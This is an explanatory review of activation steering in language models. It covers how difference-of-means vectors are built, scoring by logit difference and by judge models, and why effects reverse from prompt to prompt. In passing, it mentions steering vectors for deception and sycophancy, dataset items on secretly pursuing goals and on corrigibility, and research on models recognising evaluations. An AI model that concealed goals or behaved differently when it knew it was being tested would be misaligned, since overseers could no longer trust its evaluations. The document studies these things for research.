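# Why activation steering works on some prompts and fails on others

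## Activation steering and how its results are scored

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs. As the model turns a prompt into an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to some of these activations. The model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) and the text of the prompt stay the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Whoever runs the model can switch steering off immediately.

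Steering often works when results are averaged over many prompts, but it is much less dependable on any single prompt. The same vector at the same strength can increase the target behaviour on one prompt, have no effect on a second, reduce it on a third, and make the answer to a fourth incoherent. To explain this, we need to know what the vector changes inside the model, how researchers obtain it, and what they count as success.

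### From prompt to next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes 1777. For each number, the model then looks up a list of values learned in training. Each list has 4,096 values in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023 and that many steering studies use.

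The lists pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's list separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is the activation that steering alters. Anything added to it at layer 13 becomes part of the input to layer 14 and all later layers.

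After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation of the last token into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The denominator cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the natural logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their logits. A difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, a difference of 1 means the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second, and a difference of 3 means it is about 20 times as likely.

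### Building and adding the vector

The most common steering vector is a difference of means. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for computing it, contrastive activation addition. The method starts from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. Braun takes an example from a dataset on short-sighted preferences: would the model rather have (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now? The researcher makes two texts from this question, identical except for the last letter, which is B in the positive example (the short-sighted choice) and A in the negative one. The researcher then runs the model on both texts, records the activation at the answer letter at one chosen layer, and subtracts the negative example's activation from the positive one's.

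Because the two texts share the question, much of what is peculiar to it cancels. What remains should reflect the choice, along with the trivial difference between the letters A and B. Averaging over many questions, with the target answer under A in some and under B in others, removes most of the letter effect. With N questions xᵢ, target answers yᵢ⁺ and opposite answers yᵢ⁻, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

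where a(x, y) is the recorded activation. This equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. Braun used 250 questions per vector, for each of 36 behaviours.

To steer, one replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α should push the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion-parameter version. They added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, instead steered five neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every token of the prompt and the answer when the model wrote free-form answers.

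Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because papers scale their vectors differently. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, a strength of 1 moves the average activation for examples without the behaviour to the average for examples with it. Panickssery and colleagues first rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours, so a strength of 1 does not have the same meaning in their experiments.

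A small example shows the arithmetic. Shrink the activations to two numbers each, and take three training questions:

| Question | With target answer | With opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |

The average difference, and so the steering vector, is (2, 0). No single question but the third has a difference pointing exactly that way.

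Suppose a new prompt has the activation (0.5, 2) and the target answer is "Yes". In this example, the logit for "Yes" is the first number, and the logit for "No" is half the second. Without steering, the logits are 0.5 and 1, which gives "Yes" a probability of 38% against "No". At α = 1, the activation becomes (2.5, 2), the logits are 2.5 and 1, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 82%. At α = −1, it is 8%.

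In this toy model, steering at α = 1 adds exactly 2 to the difference between the logits on every prompt, whatever the starting activation, because the step from activation to logits is linear. Real models have many more layers above the point of intervention, and these are non-linear, so the effect of the same addition depends on what else is in the stream. With lettered options, the target answer is A on some questions and B on others, so the later layers have to turn the same addition into a higher score for whichever letter fits. If those layers were purely linear, the addition would raise the same letter's score every time, helping on some questions and hurting on the rest. Steering can work on such questions only because the later layers are non-linear, which also means its effect can differ from prompt to prompt.

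### Origins and present use

Before today's language models existed, researchers added directions to the internal values of image generators to put smiles on faces. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made each vector for a language model from a single pair of prompts, whereas earlier methods had searched for each vector by numerical optimisation. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the result by a coefficient and added it to the activations at the start of a new prompt. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90% in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

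In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. They thought a fixed vector might be less effective because it pushes in the same direction whatever the input. In their tests, computing a new vector for each input worked considerably better but required more computation. Panickssery and colleagues kept the fixed vector but averaged it over hundreds of question pairs to reduce noise, and tested it on seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat. Later papers often cite their work as Rimsky et al. 2024.

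Activation steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space. Successful steering is evidence for the hypothesis, though perhaps weaker than it looks. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four tasks at four strengths, which is hard to reconcile with one direction representing one concept.

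In 2026 people use steering to adjust tone, factuality and safety-related behaviour without retraining, and to study models' internals. Anthropic has applied it to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers steered the model along internal features related to evaluations (Hua, *Tim Hua's Shortform*). In June 2026 the company announced that Claude Fable 5 would covertly limit its help with building frontier models, and named steering vectors among the possible means (quoted in Willison, 2026). After protests, it replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model, according to Zvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Other researchers inject concepts into activations to find out whether a model can detect them, and Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, calls the results "fairly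 messy". Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that an edit GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of a small Qwen model, which improved the model's mathematics, is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the current activation.

No laboratory appears to have published prompt-by-prompt steering results for a frontier model. Such results would most likely appear in a system card, the report a developer issues with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on evaluation awareness, but system cards can lack information even on broader questions about effect size. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the share of audit transcripts with a high score for evaluation awareness (43%) but little or no estimate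 of how that awareness changes behaviour. The evidence on single prompts comes mostly from open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Scoring by logit difference

The cheaper way to score steering uses two-option questions that played no part in building the vector. The prompt stops just before the answer letter, and the researcher reads off the logits for the two possible letters. The logit difference is

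m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

that is, the score of the answer showing the target behaviour minus the score of its opposite. Computing m with and without steering shows how far the vector moved the model on that question. There is no text to generate and no sampling noise, so Braun could test 500 questions for each behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues reported the probability of the target answer instead. On corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to oneself), it averaged 0.57 over 50 questions in Llama 2 13B Chat, rose to 0.83 at α = 1 and fell to 0.45 at α = −1.

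Steering can change the logit difference m without changing the answer. If m rises from −6 to −3, the target answer goes from about 0.2% to about 5% relative to its rival, and the model will still nearly always choose the other letter. A much smaller change can flip the choice if m starts near zero. Whether steering succeeded on the first prompt depends on whether the score measures the change in m or the model's answer.

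The measure also compares only the two answer letters, at a single position. Strong steering may make both letters so unlikely that an unrelated token becomes the most likely continuation, yet m can still indicate success. A model that picks the right letter may also write a paragraph that doesn't show the behaviour, or one that becomes incoherent after the first sentence.

### Scoring by a judge model

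Alternatively, the steered model writes an answer and a second language model rates it. Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had it score coherence separately. The coherence score is important because large steering strengths degrade the text, and a garbled reply full of agreement could get the same behaviour score as a fluent sycophantic one.

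A judge model scores the text a user would see, but its scores are less exact. Panickssery and colleagues warn that GPT-4's ratings can change with the wording of the instructions and may have biases that human raters do not share, though they found good agreement between a sample of its ratings and their own. Bajwa and Poesio did not measure their judge's agreement with people. They also averaged only 24 answers for each vector and strength, which is enough to show a large shift but reveals little about any one prompt.

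Bajwa and Poesio's experiments show that the same vector at the same strength can succeed on one score and fail on others. In one test, a supposed professor states a wrong sum and asks what the model believes. Adding a difference-of-means vector for sycophancy at a strength of 1 raised the judge's average sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42, a near-complete success. But the text was badly damaged, with coherence at 4.17, down from 9.21 at half that strength. They also had the steered model read a transcript and answer YES or NO to whether the assistant in it was sycophantic. On their scale for this readout, 0 means no effect and 1 means a shift as large as the usual gap between transcripts without and with the behaviour. The result was −0.92, a shift almost that large in the wrong direction.

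The reverse happened with a vector for recognising high-stakes situations. On real conversations, at a strength of 2, the YES/NO readout rose by 1.34, while the judge's rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38.

These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the YES/NO readout differs from the usual logit difference because the model assesses somebody else's conversation rather than choosing its own answer. The results therefore do not establish how often a logit difference and a judge would disagree on the same prompt. Judging by Panickssery and colleagues' averages, such disagreement may also occur with ordinary two-option questions. Adding their sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic option in Llama 2 13B Chat, from 0.63 to 0.60, but raised GPT-4's rating of free answers from 0.58 to 1.26 in the 7-billion-parameter model, although the difference in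 model size makes the comparison less reliable. Bajwa and Poesio recommend choosing a measure by its purpose, with a readout for someone building a monitor and judged text for someone who wants to change what the model does.

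## The effect of steering on a single prompt

The effect of steering on a prompt is a comparison between what the model does with the vector and what it does without it. Donald Rubin set out a statistical language for such comparisons in 1974, for experiments on people, and Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) gave it the simple form that suits steering.

### Potential outcomes

Holland considers a population of units, each of which could receive either a treatment or a control. Every unit has two potential outcomes, one under the treatment and one under the control, and the causal effect on that unit is the difference between them. With people, we can observe only one of the two. If a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, nobody can find out what the same pupil would have scored after a year on the old one. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal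 Inference.

In steering, the unit is a prompt x. The treatment is adding αv at a stated layer and set of token positions, and the control is running the model unchanged. Write Y₁(x) for the outcome with steering and Y₀(x) for the outcome without it. Three effects follow:

- per-prompt effect: τ(x) = Y₁(x) − Y₀(x)
- average effect: the mean of τ(x) over a stated set of prompts
- conditional average effect: the mean of τ(x) over only those prompts in the set that share a given feature, such as a topic or an answer format

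Holland describes how to get around the problem with a light switch by trying it both ways, provided that the room's response does not depend on when one tries it and the first trial does not affect the second. Patients rarely meet these conditions, but a language model very nearly does, because its weights stay the same between runs and a new run keeps nothing from the previous one. A researcher can therefore measure the logit difference with and without the vector and subtract one from the other. Apart from tiny numerical differences between machines, the result is the exact effect on that prompt rather than an estimate.

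Measuring the effect of steering on some prompts does not give its effect on a new one. An operator could run each new prompt with and without steering and compare the results, but that requires an extra run and a way to score the outcome immediately. Predicting the effect from the prompt's features takes less work, and a conditional average effect is one such prediction.

The measured effect also depends on the control. The difference between a steered run and an unsteered one combines the effect of the particular direction with the effect of any disturbance of that size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) separated the two for 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength in four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while random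 vectors of the same length moved it by almost nothing. These are averages, so some individual prompts may still be sensitive to any disturbance.

Finally, the effect of steering measured on one version of a question may have the opposite sign on another version with the same content. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with the answers always listed as A, B and C in that order. It then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. With the original lettering, steering raised the score of the target answer relative to its rival by 4.63, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and corrected for the effect of random vectors. When A, B and C stood for normal, expected and taboo, steering lowered the same measure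 by 0.97. It still favoured the letter that had marked the target answer when the vector was built. On another dataset, about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

### Averages and reversals

Suppose steering adds 2 logits on 70% of prompts and subtracts 2 on the other 30%. The average effect is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = +0.8. A vector that adds 0.8 on every prompt has the same average, and so does one that adds 8 on a tenth of prompts and nothing on the rest. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about, here a single prompt, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

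Conditional averages can reveal the reversal if we group the prompts by a feature related to it. Suppose the target answer is "Yes" on 50 of 100 such prompts and "No" on the other 50. If all 30 reversals fall among the "No" prompts, the average effect is +2 for "Yes" and −0.4 for "No". An operator could then steer only where the target answer is "Yes", but would miss 20 "No" prompts on which steering works. Splitting the same 100 prompts by a feature unrelated to the reversals would give about +0.8 in both groups, and the effect would look uniform. Holland points out that, in general, different subgroup averages rule out a constant effect, whereas equal ones only make it plausible.

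With a language model, one can list the effect of steering on each prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this for 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts. The researchers also averaged the effects separately by answer letter and by whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No". These averages often differed widely, although the examples used to build each vector had been balanced between the options. When nobody knows in advance which prompt feature matters, estimators such as causal forests can search for it.

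### Logits and probabilities

Whether two prompts respond equally depends on the scale of measurement. Here steering adds exactly 2 to the logit difference each time:

| Probability of target answer without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | +0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |

The effect in logits is the same, but the effect in probability is about nine times as large on the second prompt as on the third. For small shifts, the change in a probability p is roughly p(1 − p) times the change in the logit difference. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

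On a single prompt, steering moves the logit difference and the probability in the same direction, because the probability rises whenever the logit difference does. But the average effects over many prompts can have opposite signs. Suppose 70% of prompts start at a probability of 0.99 and gain 2 logits, while the other 30% start at 0.50 and lose 2 logits. The first group gains less than 0.01 in probability, and the second loses 0.38. The average effect is then +0.8 in logits and −0.11 in probability.

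*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (Fu and Slough, 2025) describes the same problem in political science. In one example, a disaster changes how much voters value the politician in office, but researchers can see only the votes. If support falls equally for everyone, only people who were close to switching change their votes, so the effect on votes is larger in groups with more of those people. Fu and Slough prove that when the measured outcome is a non-linear transformation of what the treatment acts on, differences between groups are not evidence for a particular mechanism. By the same reasoning, if steering raises the probability of a sycophantic answer more on political questions than on arithmetic, the vector may still have the same effect inside the model on both, and the political questions may just have started closer to a probability of 0.5.

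Tan and colleagues prefer logits because they expect the logit difference to vary more linearly with the model's activations. This supports using logits to study the vector's effect on the model, although the layers between the vector and the logits are non-linear. Probability is the natural scale for measuring how often users will see the behaviour. If that probability is already 0.95, steering can raise it by at most 0.05.

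### Sampling noise and real variation

With generated text, the outcome on a prompt is the probability that an answer shows the behaviour, and the researcher has to estimate it from a limited number of randomly sampled answers. With K answers in each condition and true probabilities p₁ with steering and p₀ without, the standard error of the estimated per-prompt effect is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₀(1 − p₀)/K]

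With ten answers per condition and a true probability of 0.5 in both, the standard error of the difference is √0.05, or about 0.22. If steering had no effect on any of 100 such prompts, about 26 would still show a difference of at least 30 percentage points, half of them gains and half losses. A researcher could easily mistake these for steerable and anti-steerable prompts and start looking for what distinguishes them. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 200 answers per condition.

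The statistician Stephen Senn has spent years pointing out this mistake in medicine. In *Individual response to treatment*, Senn (2004) imagines 1,000 patients who each try a new drug once, with success in 700. The drug could work every time for 70% of patients, or 70% of the time for every patient, in which case there are no "responders" to identify. The result fits both explanations equally well, but most people conclude the first. The same problem arises in steering when a judge scores one sampled answer per prompt and 70% succeed. Scoring a second answer to each prompt would help to tell the two explanations apart. If steering always works on 70% of prompts and never on the rest, every prompt repeats its result. If it works 70% of the time on every prompt, 49% of prompts succeed twice, 42% once and 9% not at all.

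Cut-offs make this problem worse. Senn describes an asthma treatment that improves every patient's breathing test by 250 ml more than its comparator, where doctors count 200 ml as a worthwhile difference. If single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 100 ml, 36% of patients will appear not to benefit after one comparison. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) reports a real trial in which 71 patients received two doses of a drug, and eight responded to the lower dose but not the higher one. Senn thinks the most likely explanation is that their response varied from one occasion to the next. Similarly, steering may succeed on a prompt at α = 1 and fail at α = 1.5 because the model's answers vary from one sample to the next. The higher strength may also have caused the failure, since strong steering damages text. Only repeated answers at both strengths can distinguish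 these explanations.

Senn's remedy is to give each patient both treatments more than once. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that such trials are rare because they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical, and because they assume that each treatment wears off before the next begins. None of this troubles a researcher with a language model, who needs only to generate more answers. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, explain what the repetition makes possible: an estimate of how much the treatment effect really differs between patients, apart from other sources of variation. For steering, the calculation is roughly

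variance of estimated effects = variance of true effects + average squared standard error

Suppose the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts, and each has a standard error of 0.22. The variances are 0.09 and 0.05, which leaves 0.04 for real variation between prompts, or a standard deviation of 0.20. These figures can also improve the estimate for a single prompt. For patients, Araujo and colleagues recommend shrinkage, a weighted average of the patient's own result and the overall result. Applied to prompts with an average effect of 0.15, shrinkage changes an estimate of 0.60 to 0.15 + (0.04/0.09) × 0.45 = 0.35.

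Sampling more answers per prompt does not make up for having too few prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares retrained models rather than steered ones, used 200 prompts with eight answers from each of four models. Its derivation shows that extra answers reduce the noise from generation but not the variation across prompts. Estimating an average effect for a class of prompts therefore requires many prompts, while studying reversal on a particular prompt requires many answers to it. In both cases it helps to compare steered and unsteered answers on the same prompts, since a prompt that is hard with steering is often hard without it.

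The amount of noise depends on the outcome being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11% of the variance in originality to random differences between one model's answers, but 34% of the variance in how much the model produced. Raj avoided random draws by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely token. This makes the comparison repeatable, but it uses only one text per condition. Where two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny push can change the text that follows, even though the probabilities have hardly changed.

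### Three definitions of success

Researchers use different measures to judge whether steering succeeded on a prompt. They may measure the change in the outcome at one strength, which is the per-prompt effect defined above. Tan and colleagues instead measure the logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. They call the slope of this line the steerability, and they call a prompt with a negative slope anti-steerable.

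In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5-nano to label each generated answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. If the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the goal is to include emojis, a plain definition is under-steered, a definition with emojis is a success, and an endless row of emojis is over-steered. The model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators on 600 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

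These definitions can give three verdicts on one prompt. Take an invented prompt in which a user states a wrong sum and the target behaviour is to agree:

| Strength α | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |

Steering at α = 1 raises the logit difference from −3 to −1, so the per-prompt effect is +2 and, by that measure, steering has worked. But negative strengths raise the logit difference even more than positive ones do, so the fitted slope is −0.68 and the prompt counts as anti-steerable. The probability of the agreeing answer at α = 1 is still only 27%. If the model's free-form answer corrects the sum, a judge will label it under-steered.

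The curve is invented, but Raj found a similar shape in an average over open-ended questions. Steering towards hallucination raised the judge's mean hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0–4 scale, and steering away from it raised the score by about as much. A slope is the right summary for someone who wants to turn a behaviour both up and down with one vector, but it would wrongly rule out the invented prompt for someone who will only use α = 1.

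A judge's label has a different limitation, because it describes only the steered answer and does not compare it with the unsteered one. The answer may contain emojis that the model would have used anyway. Fan and colleagues therefore excluded every pair of prompt and target behaviour that already succeeded without steering. This prevents steering from getting credit for what the model does unaided, but it also means that their success rates cannot show cases where steering removes a behaviour that was already present. Their dataset also has only one answer for each of about 1.4 million combinations of model, method, behaviour, prompt and strength. If the model sampled those answers at random, a single label cannot distinguish a resistant prompt from an unlucky draw.

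The two measures of Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector still disagree when both come from the same models. When Gao and colleagues tested the vector on Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, it lowered the two-option score by 0.48 but raised the judges' ratings of open-ended answers by 1.11. The refusal vector produced a large gain on the two-option questions but no clear change in the open-ended answers. Poor judging is unlikely to be the cause, since the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 answers.

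*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares several ways of computing a vector and finds that the difference of means performs best on most datasets, both on multiple-choice questions and on judged open-ended answers. This is some evidence that the two measures agree, but they can rank the same method first and still differ on which prompts it works on.

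## How widely the effect varies between prompts

Early steering papers mostly reported averages over a set of prompts. Tan and colleagues were the first to report and analyse the effect on each prompt. They tested each vector on new questions of the same kind as those used to build it, with the same instructions.

### The spread on two-option questions

Most of the questions come from a collection of test items written by a language model, with 1,000 items for each of more than 100 behaviours. One item asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by working in secret, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. Tan and colleagues randomly chose three datasets from each category of persona questions, which cover topics such as politics, religion and personality. They then added datasets on sycophancy, truthfulness and risks from advanced AI, bringing the total to 40.

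They built each vector from 40% of a dataset's questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half, usually 500 questions. They added the vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each test question, they computed the steerability, which is the slope of the logit difference as the steering strength goes from −1.5 to 1.5.

Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including some below zero. On questions about accepting a new goal that is no more dangerous than the old one, the median slope was high and most prompts clustered around a single peak, though with a lot of spread. Datasets with low medians more often had two peaks, one on each side of the median and some distance from it. Questions about short-sighted preferences are an example. In some datasets one of the two clusters lay below zero, and in many of these, nearly half the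 prompts were anti-steerable.

Later experiments also found frequent reversals. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of samples moved the wrong way in Llama 2 7B Chat, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports slopes fitted on 13 of the 40 datasets, using the best single layer for each behaviour. The slope was zero or negative on 25% of prompts in Llama 2 7B Chat, 17% in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and 48% in Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent model. The average slope in Qwen3-32B was only 0.23, compared with 1.26 and 1.49 in the older two models. When the average effect is that weak, small differences between prompts are enough to reverse it.

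Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of layer or the range of steering strengths explained the poor results. They repeated the search over layers on the worst datasets, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. They also refitted the slopes over other ranges of strength and found the same overall trends. Both checks concern averages over a dataset, so another layer or strength might still suit a particular reversed prompt.

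The datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' average slopes. The amount of variation within a dataset was less consistent between the models, with a correlation of 0.47. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. These correlations compare whole datasets, so they do not show that the same prompts reverse in both models.

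### Steerability bias

Tan and colleagues use the term "steerability bias" for the gaps mentioned earlier between target answers under A and under B, and between "Yes" and "No". These gaps appeared even though the training questions were balanced.

Whether steering worked better towards A or B depended on the dataset. It worked better towards B on questions about accepting a new goal, and towards A on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model. Steering also tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes", with many exceptions.

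Such a bias can produce two peaks, as in this invented dataset. Suppose the target is under A in half the prompts and under B in the other half. The slopes average 2 for the A prompts and −1 for the B prompts, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is +0.5, a modest positive effect, even though 43% of all prompts are anti-steerable (2% of the A prompts and 84% of the B prompts). Each group's average lies 1.5 from the overall average, so the letter contributes 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance in slopes, while variation within the groups contributes 1. The letter therefore explains 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of the variance.

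Tan and colleagues did this kind of calculation for each real dataset, measuring how much of the variance the letter explained and then how much more "Yes" or "No" explained. Together, the two explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The unexplained variance may reflect other biases that nobody has identified. It cannot be sampling noise, because logit differences have none. Where a behaviour hardly responds to steering, Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may treat it as several separate behaviours or may not represent it linearly, or that there was too little training data or the data was of poor quality.

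Balanced training data do not prevent the bias. Balancing removes most of the letter difference from the vector, but it does not make the later layers equally good at raising the scores for A and B. The bias therefore has a different cause from the letter-following that Gao and colleagues found in vectors built with a fixed lettering.

Correcting the model's baseline preference does not help either. Language models often favour one letter before anyone steers them, and a standard remedy is to estimate that preference and subtract it from the scores. If the model favours A by c logits, then on a question with its target under A the corrected effect of steering is

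(m₁ − c) − (m₀ − c) = m₁ − m₀

where m₁ and m₀ are the logit differences with and without the vector. The correction cancels. It shifts the whole line of logit difference against strength up or down and leaves the slope alone. To change the slope, the correction would have to be different at each steering strength, which means estimating how the vector itself alters the preference for a letter. Even that would leave the variation among prompts with the same target letter.

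### Personality traits and public figures

The effect also depends on the kind of behaviour the vector is for. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. For each vector, they wrote five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that encourage its opposite or a neutral answer, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They then added the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15. They compared this with a plain instruction, "You are [persona description]", followed by the question. GPT-4.1 rated answers to 1,000 test prompts per behaviour from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

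| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering had mixed results on style. It worked for double spacing but often did worse than an instruction at making the model write in capitals.

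Bas and Novak attribute the pattern to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. In their view, a personality trait is a continuous tendency that affects how the model says almost anything, so adding one direction can strengthen it. Playing Marie Curie requires particular facts, which a vector cannot supply unless the context has already brought them into use.

The public-figure result fits this explanation, but it does not show that missing knowledge is the cause. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.1 when told whom to imitate, so it had enough knowledge to satisfy the judge. If knowledge played a part, it was because the vector failed to bring it into use. Bas and Novak did not test this directly, as they could have by asking the steered model factual questions about Curie's life. The explanation also does not account for the trouble with capital letters, which require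 no biographical knowledge.

When they varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. In the table, however, personality traits rank above archetypes. Only the public figures did badly in both comparisons. The ranking of the other categories may therefore depend as much on the chosen strength as on the type of behaviour.

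Another possible explanation is that the change needed varies more from question to question for a public figure than for a trait. An extravert can answer questions about holidays and work with the same added enthusiasm. A model imitating Curie would need to mention her laboratory in one answer and her childhood in Warsaw in another, but the vector adds the same numbers each time. This would also make pirates and doctors harder to steer toward than personality traits. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation against the one based on knowledge.

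The high scores also need some caution. Bas and Novak compare steering with prompting, and their category averages do not show what the unsteered model would have scored. A chat model may already seem agreeable or conscientious, so part of the 90.8 may not come from the vector. Steering also damaged the answers. Average coherence was 49.3, against about 88 with prompting, and average relevance to the question was 44.0, against 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1.

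Such damage can raise some behaviour scores. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge may score nonsense as hallucination even when steering has failed. It accepts a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 answers pass a minimum fluency standard. Steering towards hallucination is one of Bas and Novak's most striking successes, scoring more than 60 points above prompting. With coherence this low, some of that gain may come from incoherent text.

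Their averages cover whole behaviours and categories, so they do not reveal how many individual prompts reversed.

### Reversal without answer letters

Because of steerability bias, reversal might be an artefact of two-option questions. If the letter A or B decides whether steering works, the problem might disappear when the model writes ordinary sentences. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that free-text answers ultimately matter most, but say they used two options because success in free text is hard to measure objectively. They also support the format by noting that the two option letters consistently had the highest logits, and that earlier work found that when an answer starts with a letter, the rest is usually consistent with that letter.

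The best support for the objection comes from experiments on steering summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers, using vectors built from 100 pairs of contrasting texts for each property. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 250 articles per setting. Average sentiment, topic and readability moved as intended. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, average sentiment on news articles was −0.30 at a strength of −1, −0.08 without steering and 0.20 at a strength of 1. Toxicity hardly changed until the strength exceeded about 2, which the researchers attribute to safety training.

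A steering vector can have a regular effect on free text, at least for sentiment, topic and readability. But these results are averages over articles, so they do not give the share of summaries that moved the wrong way.

Raj tested behaviours closer to those in the two-option studies, with 24 open questions for each behaviour in each of four models, using vectors and strengths already chosen on two-option questions. Sycophancy shifted as intended, with the judge's average score on a 0–4 scale going from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The shift was much larger on questions about language-technology research than on political ones. Negative steering lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. The hallucination score rose with both negative and positive steering.

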